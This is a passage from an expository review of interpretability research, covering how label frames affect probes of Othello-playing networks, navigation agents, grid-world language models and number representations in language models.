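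Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used only the relative labels. They trained new networks of the same size on ordinary Othello, on variants with different rules (in one, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour), and on mixtures of two games. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked in every game, and adding their directions changed the predicted moves. In networks that had learned two games with different rules, probes for one game could be used to edit the board of the other nearly as well as that game's own probes.

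One of their experiments also produced a harmless change of frame. They trained a network on ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated at first, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). After a rotation fitted at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted the same way. A fixed rotation is one of the conversions a linear probe can learn, so unlike absolute colours, the scrambled tokens did not make the board hard for the probe to read.

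In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) fine-tuned seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello games and measured how often they predicted illegal moves. With the full set of random games, less than 0.1% of predicted moves were illegal. They then looked for a linear map to align one model's internal vectors with another's. They also checked whether a model's vectors for neighbouring squares were similar, and showed cases where the square with the most similar vector was adjacent on the board. They trained no probes for the board state, so they used neither the black/white nor the mine/yours labels.

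Their results are weaker evidence about the board than they appear. In the abstract, they claim up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but the highest similarity in the paper's table of aligned models is 97.2%. These comparisons also used models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, such models made illegal predictions between 27% and 38% of the time, so two of them can be highly similar without both tracking the board well. Chawla and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the Othello finding holds across architectures. It shows that many architectures can learn legal play, but it cannot show whether they store colours or owners.

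### What the new labels overturned

Changing the labels refuted Li and colleagues' claim that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. They had inferred this from the failure of linear probes, but the inference assumed that black and white were the right categories. Labeling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead cut a linear probe's peak error from 25% to 0.4%, with the network's weights unchanged.

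The earlier paper's main claim, that the network computes the state of the board from move sequences and that changing this state changes the moves, still holds. The new results strengthen it, because a linear probe is less able than a nonlinear one to work out the board itself. Nanda and colleagues say that their results "do not contradict" the earlier paper but add to it. That is true of the main claim, but its phrase "nonlinear in an essential way" holds only if the property being represented is the colour of each disc. Colour is a nonlinear function of what the network stores linearly, and the later work does not make a linear probe for black and white succeed.

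Nanda and colleagues argue that whether a representation is linear depends partly on how the property is described. Suppose a neuron in a network that models gravity has a value equal to the squared distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call the representation nonlinear, while someone who noticed that Newton's law uses the squared distance would call it linear. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

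The Othello edits limit this argument. An observer may describe the board in either frame, but the layers that compute the next move respond correctly to edits along a fixed "mine" direction, whichever frame the observer finds more natural. This is a reason to prefer the relative frame as an account of this network, in addition to the simpler probes it allows.

The case for a board representation is also stronger for the network trained on random games than for the one trained on championship games. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes reached only 90.6% accuracy on the championship network. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites later work in which a championship-trained network failed to treat the same board as the same state, predicting a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction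 of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid.

### The tiles that had just flipped

Labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" made the board readable, but the network had also encoded other information. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Most squares don't flip on a given move, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe finds. The F1 score rose from 75% at the earliest layer to 97% at the best one.

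No earlier probe had tested for a signal that a disc had just flipped, and flipping isn't an explicit part of the training task. To see whether the network used this signal, Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square. If later layers rely on the signal, the network should then favour moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. The mean error for this altered board fell from 1.686 without the edit to 0.486 with it. This is a large drop, but the error is still nearly five times as high as after editing the disc's owner directly, so the signal seems to be only one contributor to the network's representation of the board.

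In the relative frame, a flipped disc keeps its label of "yours", while every other disc already on the board switches between "mine" and "yours". Suppose Black traps a white disc. Before the move, the disc is "yours" from Black's point of view. After the move, the disc is black, but the turn has passed to White, so it is still "yours" from the new player's point of view. Of these discs, only the flipped ones change their absolute labels.

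Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't compute the board by updating it one move at a time through a whole game, because that would take about 60 layers and this network has 8. They treat the variable as a clue to how the network does compute the board. Cao and colleagues describe later work that found part of the mechanism, a neuron in an early MLP layer that becomes active after a trapping move and changes the board representation to flip the opponent's discs.

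### Late in the game, moves can come before the board

If the network always computed the full board and then derived the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They then applied the network's output layer to the activations at each layer to find where its top predictions first matched the full set of legal moves.

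In the first half of the game, the correct board usually appeared before the correct moves or at the same layer. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. The network may not need all 64 squares, but the pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be right, and when they required only the squares that make each legal move legal.

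Simpler rules may be enough by then, because a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves as the board fills up. A network could do well by combining "this square is empty" with a few facts about the square's surroundings. Its internal representation of the board still has some influence, though. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on positions after move 30, the mean error was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit. They suggest that the network has more than one way to compute legal moves, or that it makes a rough guess in early layers and uses the board representation to refine it later.

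Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had much less effect late in the game, and took this as a sign that the network might be relying on surface statistics. This does not directly conflict with the result from Nanda and colleagues, who edited all the layers. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, which leaves the network more chances to recover the original answer from elsewhere.

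The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network stops computing the board well because it has an easier way to predict moves, or learned the easier way because the board is hard to compute. The network's play also becomes slightly less reliable. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

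Some of the decline in probe accuracy could come from the labels. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" as black on odd moves and white on even ones. When a player misses a turn, the game sequence has no token for it, so white plays the odd moves until someone misses another turn. If the network tracks the true player to move, labels based on odd and even moves would mark its "mine" discs as "yours" for that part of the game, and the probe would lose accuracy even though the network had computed the board correctly.

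## Positions on a map and positions relative to the agent

In Othello, the label frame and the model frame can be related in only two ways, because only two players take turns. An agent that moves through space can stand in many places and face many directions, and each combination gives a different conversion between positions relative to the agent and positions on a map.

Allocentric coordinates give positions on a fixed map, like the clerk's list in the bakery example. Egocentric coordinates give positions from the agent's own place and heading, like the walker's notebook. Suppose an agent stands at map position a and faces compass heading θ, measured clockwise from north. An object lies f steps ahead and r steps to the right. On the map, its displacement d from the agent has an east part and a north part:

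d_E = f sin θ + r cos θ

d_N = f cos θ − r sin θ

The object's map position is p = a + d, so converting egocentric to allocentric coordinates takes a rotation and then a shift. These two steps affect a linear probe very differently.

### A shift of origin

Suppose a network linearly encodes its own map position, a, and an object's offset from it, d, measured along the map's axes. A linear probe can then recover the object's map position, p, by adding the two. This works even though a varies from example to example, because the activations encode its value each time. Similarly, if the network encodes p and a linearly, a linear probe can recover d, since d = p − a. So when a network linearly encodes its own position, a linear probe's good score on map coordinates can't show whether the network stores map positions or offsets from itself.

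If the network doesn't encode the agent's position, the probe can only partly predict its labels. Suppose the agent's and object's positions vary independently across the map, and each coordinate has variance V. Then d has variance 2V and covariance V with p, so R² is V² / (V × 2V) = 0.5. This score could be mistaken for a sign of a noisy encoding, as could the middling scores from unbalanced Othello data.

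### A rotation by the agent's heading

Now suppose the network encodes f and r. The equations for d multiply them by the sine and cosine of the heading, which a weighted sum of f and r can't do. If all headings are equally common and the heading is independent of where objects lie, sin θ and cos θ both average zero. The covariance between d_E and f is then E[f²]E[sin θ] + E[fr]E[cos θ] = 0, and the other covariances are zero for the same reason. Least squares therefore sets all the weights to zero, so R² is 0.

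The agent stands in the central cell, (3, 3), of a five-by-five grid, with a key two steps ahead and one to the right. The key's egocentric coordinates are the same in every row below.

| Heading | Displacement (east, north) | Key's cell (column, row from the south) |
|---|---|---|
| North | (1, 2) | (4, 5) |
| East | (2, −1) | (5, 2) |
| South | (−1, −2) | (2, 1) |
| West | (−2, 1) | (1, 4) |

The four displacements add up to zero, so the probe's best guess is the agent's own cell, where the key never is. The probe makes the same guess for every other pair of egocentric coordinates.

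The probe can recover part of the information if the agent faces some directions more often than others. If the agent faces north 70% of the time and each of the other three directions 10% of the time, cos θ averages 0.6 and sin θ averages 0. With objects spread equally in all directions, R² is then 0.6² = 0.36, and it would be 1 if the agent always faced north.

Two other effects can raise a probe's score even if it doesn't read the object's location. First, objects may tend to lie in front of the agent, as they do when the agent reports only what it sees. If every object is one, two or three steps straight ahead, a probe that reads only the agent's heading can predict two steps in that direction every time and reach an R² of 0.86. Second, the labels may be map positions instead of displacements from the agent. If the agent's position has four times the variance of the displacement and is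 independent of it, a probe that reads only the agent's position can predict the object's position with an R² of 0.8. Probing for the displacement, and comparing the result with that of a probe given only heading and position, would reveal both effects.

### When each cell has its own label

Many studies label a map cell by cell, which makes even a pure shift nonlinear. Suppose an agent in a corridor stands at cell 0 or 1, and a key lies zero or one step further along. The key's position is the sum of the two numbers, which a linear probe can compute. But a separate yes-or-no probe for cell 1 must output "yes" when exactly one of the numbers is 1. This is the XOR problem again, which a linear probe can't solve.

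A single softmax over all the cells avoids the problem when there is one object to find. If cell k gets the score 2kp − k², which is linear in the object's position p, the cell nearest p gets the highest score. This doesn't help with a map of walls, where many cells can be occupied at once.

Suppose a network stores the agent's cell, a, and whether there is a wall at each offset from the agent. Whether map cell k contains a wall is then stored at offset k − a, which changes as the agent moves. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of n cells, walls are placed independently and the map's edges wrap around, a linear probe for cell k fitted by least squares gives each offset a weight of 1/n. Its R² is also 1/n, or 0.04 on a five-by-five grid. If the agent always stands in the same cell, R² is 1.

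### What decoders find in navigation agents

Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues made an early comparison of the two frames in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018). They used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach destinations in London, Paris and New York, using photographs from Google Street View. The agent was given each destination as a list of the destination's proximities to fixed landmarks, which did not depend on where the agent was. One recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, received this list and the visual input and passed a short summary to a second network that chose the actions. The researchers hoped that the first network would convert the destination's absolute position into a direction relative to the agent.

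The researchers trained decoders with one hidden layer of 128 units on the first network's 256 hidden units. The allocentric decoders classified the agent's position and the goal's position into map squares 100 metres wide, 2,500 of them in London. The egocentric decoder classified the direction to the goal into 16 bins. Its average error was about 60 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. A decoder that was exactly right a third of the time and guessed otherwise would have the same average error. The researchers show the allocentric decoders' noisy predictions along three London routes but don't report their accuracy.

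These results do not favour either frame. The goal's map position was already in the input, so a decoder could recover it even if the network had worked nothing out. The standard agent was also trained to predict its compass heading from this network, so a nonlinear decoder could have combined heading, position and goal to compute a rough egocentric direction itself. If the network did form a relative direction, it might be clearer in the summary sent to the second network, but the decoders did not read that summary.

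A navigation agent might also manage without coordinates of any kind. In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (2019), Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues examined a network that Zhu and colleagues had built in 2017. The network compares the current camera image with an image of the target and moves through a simulated room until the two match. Muryy and colleagues compared its 512-dimensional vectors for different locations, headings and targets in a bathroom. The correlation between distance in the room and distance between vectors was only 0.09 across all pairs of vectors, but 0.67 among pairs with the same target and heading.

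When plotted, the vectors clustered by target, then by camera heading within each target, with location varying along strips within each heading. Nonlinear decoders could still recover the agent's x and y coordinates. Muryy and colleagues also averaged the vectors for two places and decoded the result, expecting the midpoint. In a geometric code, the error should grow steadily with the distance between the places, but here it did not. They conclude that the vectors contain spatial information but are arranged mainly by target and heading.

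The low correlation is weaker evidence against a coordinate code than it looks, because the distance between vectors depends on every variable the network stores. If location varied little along two directions while target and heading varied a lot along others, the correlation would be near zero even though a linear probe could read location perfectly. A better test would be to train a linear probe on one combination of target and heading and apply it to the others. If the probe worked on them, the network would be using the same location directions throughout. If it worked only on the combination it was trained on, the directions would depend on context, as in the rotation example.

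### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The clearest evidence of a map comes from *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023). The agents sensed only their own movement, yet they reached their goal 95.1% of the time in simulated houses they had never visited. Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw an allocentric floor plan, marking free and blocked space, from the agent's final memory. The decoder had a hidden layer followed by several convolutional layers, and drew only areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored the plans by intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area they cover. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans decoded from the memory of an agent with random weights that had followed the same paths.

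The control matters because house layouts are predictable. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. It must have learned to do this partly from its own training on floor plans. But decoders for both kinds of memory could learn the same regularities, so the 20-point difference comes from what the trained agent stored.

At every step, the simulator adds up the agent's movements and gives the network the agent's position and heading relative to the starting point. These are coordinates on a map whose origin and axes stay fixed throughout the episode. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the network can convert egocentric experience into a map, because the simulator does the necessary trigonometry.

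In a second experiment, Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the stored information is useful for navigation. They copied an agent's final memory into another agent, trained to make the same trip using such a memory. The second agent scored 85.0% on a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, compared with 62.9% for the first. The memory helped equally on the trip back from the goal to the start, which a stored list of moves would not explain.

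A linear probe on this memory also identified with 98% accuracy whether the last move had caused a collision, although the agents have no collision sensor. A collision is the same event in both frames, so the probe did not need to rotate or shift coordinates.

There was no conclusive evidence that a map could be decoded from agents with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows simpler strategies, so these agents never need to build one. Another possibility is that the agents store their surroundings relative to their current view, in a form the decoder could not convert into a map with the data it had. Training the same decoder to draw the surroundings relative to the agent's position and heading would help distinguish these explanations.

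### A language model on a grid

Frame mismatch may also explain a recent result about language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid with walls, a goal and the agent's position. At each step, the model chose to move up, down, left or right. These are map directions and the agent has no heading, so a rotation cannot cause a mismatch, but a shift can if the model encodes walls and the goal by their offset from the agent.

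Arghal and colleagues read the residual stream at the last prompt tokens, just before the model began to reason. They attached the map coordinates (x, y) of one cell to each activation vector and trained a probe to predict whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time, and a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units was right 75.7% of the time. They take the gap as a sign that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly. They used absolute labels for all cells and did not try labels relative to the agent.

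The design of the linear probe is enough to explain much of the gap. For an activation vector h, the probe gives class c the score

w_c · h + α_c x + β_c y + b_c.

For a given grid, h is the same for every cell the experimenter asks about, so the first term adds the same amount to a class's score at every cell. The activations can shift the boundaries between classes, but these remain straight lines with fixed slopes, and each class fills a single convex region, one with no holes or dents. The outer walls of the grid form a ring around the open cells. A convex region that contains the ring must also contain everything inside it, so this probe cannot label every cell correctly, however the model encodes the map.

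Even a perfectly linear map would therefore leave a large gap. A linear probe needs separate weights for each cell, just as Nanda and colleagues' probe had separate weights for each Othello square. Switching to agent-relative labels without changing the probe's design would not fix this, because the probe would still have to combine the activations with the queried cell's coordinates.

With separate weights and a fixed grid size, comparing absolute and relative labels on the same activations would be informative. An absolute label would give the content of, say, column 4, row 7, while a relative label would give the content of the cell two columns to the right of the agent and one row up.

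| Linear score, absolute labels | Linear score, relative labels | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the nonlinear probe | Clearly lower | A linear code in map coordinates |
| Clearly lower than the nonlinear probe | Equal to the nonlinear probe or above it | A linear code relative to the agent |
| Low | Low | A nonlinear code, or a frame that neither set of labels matches |
| High | High | Both codes, or too little variation in the agent's position to separate them |

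If the model encodes the goal's position relative to the agent, a linear probe should also succeed with absolute labels on grids where the agent always stands in the same cell, just as black and white labels work on Othello positions where black is to move. Regressing on the goal's coordinates would not show which frame the model uses, because if the model also encodes the agent's position, a linear probe can convert between the frames by adding or subtracting it.

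The model could plausibly use either frame. The prompt shows row and column numbers beside the grid, so the model can copy map coordinates from it. But on an open grid, the best move depends only on the goal's offset from the agent, much as a legal move in Othello depends on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. If the grid has walls, the best move also depends on what lies between the agent and the goal.

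Arghal and colleagues did probe for one quantity that depends on the relation between agent and goal, the length of the shortest path between them. The linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one, with an R² of 0.42 against 0.40 before reasoning and 0.47 against 0.36 afterwards. This is consistent with the network encoding the goal's position relative to the agent, but supports it only weakly. Paths tend to be longer on larger grids, so a probe could predict path length partly from grid size, and path length doesn't specify direction.

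Their nonlinear probe recovered only a coarse map. It found most goals and agents but also marked several neighbouring cells, and it was less reliable on walls. When it had to choose one cell for the goal or the agent, it was off by less than two steps on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. Accuracy on the whole map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

It is unclear whether the model uses this map where the probe reads it. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, copying in activations from a run in which the agent or goal stood elsewhere. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen action in 456 attempts. Copying all layers did change it, though the main text reports this effect only for the grid tokens and the token just before the answer. Even if a linear probe with relative labels succeeded at the original site, a separate intervention would therefore be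 needed to test whether the model uses that information there.

### The same grid in different words

Even with the right labels, a spatial probe's results may depend on how the prompt describes the grid. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 models the same five-by-five grids in six text formats. Two gave the coordinates of the agent and the goal, two showed the grid with symbols or words, and two described its rows or columns in prose. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials when the coordinates were in JSON, a structured data format, but in at most 30% with any of the drawings or prose descriptions.

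Martorell then trained linear probes on this model's activations to predict 50 yes-or-no labels, one for the agent and one for the goal in each of the 25 cells. For every format and layer, the probes beat a control on held-out data. They did best around the fifth layer for stated coordinates and prose, and around the tenth for drawings.

The probes transferred badly between formats. In some cases R², averaged over layers, fell so far below zero that Martorell cut off his plot's colour scale at −15. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the mean. The drop was smaller between two formats of the same type, such as the two with coordinates. Transfer improved in the last layer, but only probes tested on their own format clearly beat the control.

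Poor transfer shows that the encoding changes with the format, but a single linear probe trained on all six formats together might still work. If each format uses its own directions in activation space, the probe can give weight to all of them at once. The rotation example is harder because the same directions stand for different map positions at different times.

Martorell found individual units whose activity correlated with the agent's position in every format. There were 448 for the x coordinate, 258 for the y coordinate and 373 for whether the agent was at the edge of the grid. He found none for any particular cell, and took this as evidence that the model does not mark specific locations the way place cells in a rat's brain do. The part of the code that stays the same across formats thus seems to use axes, while the probes' labels used cells. However, the test was somewhat biased against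 finding units for cells, because the agent occupies any one cell in only a small share of trials, and testing 25 cells instead of one coordinate requires a stricter threshold for each.

Another 286 units correlated in every format with whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal, a label that depends on the positions of both. Only 12 would do so by chance, according to a shuffled control. But when Martorell silenced all 286, the model still reached the goal in 55% of trials with the JSON format, compared with 59% when intact. Silencing the units that tracked the agent's position did not reduce success either. The model therefore doesn't need the units that encode space the same way across formats for this task, and it can probably navigate using the code specific to each format.

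## Numbers as magnitudes and numbers as digits

A network can also represent numbers in different frames, though the grid studies used labels such as "column 4" as if there were only one way to encode a number. The label for 375 could be its value, or it could be the digits 3, 7 and 5. The two are related by n = 100h + 10t + u, where h, t and u are the hundreds, tens and units digits. A linear probe for the value can make this conversion if the network encodes each digit as an amount along a direction, or if every digit in every place has its own direction, since the probe can then give "7 in the tens place" a weight of 70. It has difficulty if the network arranges the ten digits of each place around a circle.

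### A close correlation with few exact hits

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes to read numbers from the residual streams of LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The prompts asked for the sum of two numbers with 2 to 10 digits. Because the values covered a wide range, the probes predicted log₂ of each number. Correlation and R² were high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions at any layer fell within 1% of the true number.

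The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that reads only how many digits a number has will reach an R² of 0.99 if the numbers are spread evenly within each length. The probe at the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B behaved somewhat like this, giving similar predictions for numbers of the same length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the true values much more closely.

A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units had no clear advantage over the linear one, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoding is linear or nearly so. That conclusion is reasonable for a rough magnitude, but it doesn't rule out a more exact code in another form. To use such a code, the nonlinear probe would have had to learn from only a few thousand training examples how to decode up to ten digits and combine them.

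In their interventions on Mistral-7B, adding the probe's direction to six consecutive layers made the model output a larger number in up to 73% of cases. This shows that the direction affects the output, but any larger number counted as a success. In another test, they copied in activations from a run in which the first number was 9999. For the sum 5678 + 1234, replacing the activation at the digit 5 gave 10912, which is 9678 + 1234. Replacing the activation at any other digit of the first number likewise changed only that digit. Mistral-7B reads every digit as a separate token, so this result provides little evidence about how a single activation vector encodes a whole number. The probes could also read the numbers at later, non-number tokens, but patching any of those tokens except the last had almost no effect on the answer.

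### A worked example with digits on circles

Suppose a network stores the numbers 0 to 999 by placing each of the three digits on its own circle, with digit d at an angle of 36° × d. The activations then contain a cosine and a sine for each place, six values in all. The weighted sum that best predicts a single digit from its cosine and sine is

4.5 − cos(36°d) − 3.08 sin(36°d).

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
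|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

A weighted sum measures how far along one line across the circle a point lies, so it gives the same result for two points on opposite sides of the line that are equally far along it. It can't distinguish 0 from 4, or 6 from 8, but it still separates low digits from high ones. The prediction has a variance of (1² + 3.08²)/2 = 5.24, compared with 8.25 for the digits, so R² is 0.63.

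The probe predicts the whole number by multiplying its three digit predictions by 100, 10 and 1 and adding the results. When every number from 0 to 999 is equally common, the digits are independent, so R² remains 0.63 and the correlation is 0.80. The root-mean-square error is about 174, compared with 289 for always guessing the mean. The probe predicts 388.5 for each of 0, 4, 40, 44, 400, 404, 440 and 444.

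As in Othello, new labels are enough to fix the probe. A linear probe can still recover all three digits exactly from their angles if its labels treat each digit as one of ten categories instead of treating the whole number as one amount. When the true digit is d, the probe gives each candidate digit k the score cos(36°d) cos(36°k) + sin(36°d) sin(36°k), which equals cos(36°(d − k)) and is highest when k = d.

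Exact hits can also be rare when the network has no circular code. For numbers from 0 to 999, a probe with an R² of 0.99 still has a typical error of about 29. Zhu and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a noisy magnitude, a precise digit code or both. Only a probe for digits can show whether the network contains the more exact information.

### The circular probe

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, built such a probe after noticing that models' arithmetic errors often affect a single digit. For each digit place, layer and base b, they fitted a matrix P that maps the activation vector x to two dimensions. It minimises the total of

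‖Px − [cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)]‖²

over the training numbers, where d is the digit in that place. The predicted digit is b/2π times the angle of Px. The probe was right about a number only if it got every digit right.

They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2000, one at a time, and read the activations at the last token. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and held out 200. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its input doesn't separate the digits as Mistral's does.

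In base 10, the probes got 91% of the held-out numbers fully right for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. At Mistral's best layer, they got all of them right. In other bases, accuracy was usually no more than 20%. The number of digits doesn't explain the difference, because numbers up to 2000 have up to four digits in base 10 but at most three in bases 13 and 14. Base 5 did better than most, though far worse than base 10. One likely reason is that a number's last digit in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit.

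When Levy and Geva treated the whole number as one digit in base 2000, fewer than 1% of predictions were exact. This is evidence against a precise code for the whole value on one circle, but not against a rough one. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are 0.18° apart, compared with 36° for decimal digits, so the base-2000 probe has to be 200 times as precise.

The Llama probes were not trained on numbers written as words, but at the best layer they were right for 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty". They must therefore have picked up more than the identity of particular number tokens.

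### Digits as categories

The circular probe changes two things at once, the labels (digits instead of values) and the way the probe reads them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, separated these changes. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers and probed the activations at the equals sign for the hundreds digit of its answer. They compared four probes:

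- a linear probe with one output, rounded to the nearest digit
- a circular probe
- a linear probe with ten outputs, one per digit
- a nonlinear probe with 512 hidden units.

The first probe had low accuracy at every layer, while the other three reached about 92% in the last few layers. One of those three was an ordinary linear probe, so the first probe failed because it treated the digit as an amount, not because it lacked a hidden layer. The circle example predicts this result, though less sharply for these sums, which can't begin with 0 or 1. The circular probe's success also shows that two dimensions are enough to separate the digits, whereas the ten-output probe would have worked with many other arrangements of the digits too.

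The same probe designs could predict the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, even though the model gave a wrong answer in half of the examples. The probes might have done this by adding the two numbers themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on layer 5, and these could already read each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. But the probes for the answer became accurate only in much later layers, so they were probably not doing the addition.

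Sun and colleagues could also detect errors by checking whether the probe for the model's answer agreed with the probe for the correct answer. Most of their detectors were more than 90% accurate in the later layers, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Turning a digit halfway round

If a network uses the digit circles, turning one by 180° should add 5 to that digit, wrapping from 9 to 0, and leave the others unchanged. For example, turning the circle for the tens digit should change 375 to 325. Levy and Geva tested this on Llama 3 8B with prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which the model normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3, they removed the part of the activation that lay along the probe's two directions, reversed it, multiplied it by 19 and put it back.

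| Edited digit | Exact result (%) | Close result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15 | 47 |
| Tens | 10 | 50 |
| Units | 15 | 50 |

Replacing the number with a random one would give the exact result 0.1% of the time, and an edit along a linear value direction gave it less than 1% of the time. "Close" roughly means an error no larger than one step in the edited digit, so the allowed error is about 100 for the hundreds digit and 1 for the units digit. A random answer would often fall within 100 of the target but almost never within 1, so the 50% for the units digit is much stronger evidence than the 47% for the hundreds digit.

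The factor of 19 weakens the result. Levy and Geva chose the largest value at which the model still answered with a number, assuming that the model holds several representations of the number and would give more weight to an enlarged one. Such a large edit may push the network well outside its normal range, and most of the outputs were still not the intended number. Levy and Geva conclude that the digit circles affect the output, but say they have not shown that these are the only encoding of numbers. Some of the information may also have moved to later tokens before layer 3.

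### Four codes on the same embeddings

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared several number codes on the same vectors, the input embeddings of the tokens 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each model has only one embedding per number, so an ordinary classifier with separate weights for each number could not recognise a number missing from its training set.

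Their sinusoidal probe avoids this problem. It gives number i the score

(W_out sᵢ) · (W_in x),

where x is the embedding, sᵢ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of i at different frequencies, and W_out and W_in are learned matrices. The prediction is the number with the highest score. A number left out of training still has a known sᵢ, so the probe can score it. For a fixed number i, the score is a weighted sum of the embedding, which makes this a linear probe whose 1,000 sets of weights have to follow a pattern of waves.

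A binary probe had the same design but replaced sᵢ with the binary digits of i. The other two probes, one linear and one log-linear, predicted the value directly. The log-linear probe took the exponential of a weighted sum and subtracted 1. Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested probes on each group after training them on the other 19.

The sinusoidal probe did best and identified the numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model. The binary probe is a useful comparison because both probes learn two matrices and differ mainly in the code they assume. As a further control, Kadlčík and colleagues checked that their probes scored zero on random vectors and on real embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers. The probes therefore couldn't generate the answers from the wave pattern alone.

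They present the result as contradicting Zhu and colleagues' claim of a linear encoding. It shows that much more precise information was available than the linear probe had found. But the two studies used different measures, and failing to recover the exact integer doesn't rule out an approximate magnitude in the embeddings.

They also tested on a small scale whether the wave pattern matters to the model. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting their embeddings until the probe read them correctly reduced the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%.

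### The exception of OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of the wave pattern. Yet this model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It must be able to tell the numbers apart, so the probe scored low because the embeddings don't match the code it assumes, not because they lack the information. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires prior knowledge of the code and doesn't apply to this model.

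A follow-up from October 2025, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, loosened one of these assumptions. Their probe learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave from the data. They tested it in six models, on number tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy was over 90% at most layers, and most accuracies below 80% were at a model's first or last layer. But they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so the study can't explain the exception. Its claim that the code is almost universal is also based only on smaller models.

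The result for OLMo 2 32B has at least two possible explanations. The model may use a code other than waves throughout the network, or its early layers may convert the embeddings into waves. Running the newer probe on activations after the first few layers would help distinguish the two.

The new probe also introduces errors. On days of the week and months, they all fell on the first item in the list, Monday or January. When Štefánik and colleagues reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. Since the activations had not changed, these errors came from the probe, probably from the way it handles the value zero.

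An unsuitable probe can also affect conclusions about larger numbers, which Llama 3 splits into several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover the earlier pieces of these numbers from the activations at the last token. Their sinusoidal probe identified the second-to-last piece with 99% accuracy. TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations into the model's vocabulary with an affine map, reached about 50% at best for earlier number pieces. The sinusoidal probe's accuracy fell quickly, though, for numbers longer than three tokens.

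### Digits, waves and a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a code that combines a magnitude with waves. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their model, the activation for a number a is a matrix C multiplied by the list

[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

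with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this would be an ordinary helix, a circle that moves along a line as the number grows. With four, they call it a generalised helix.

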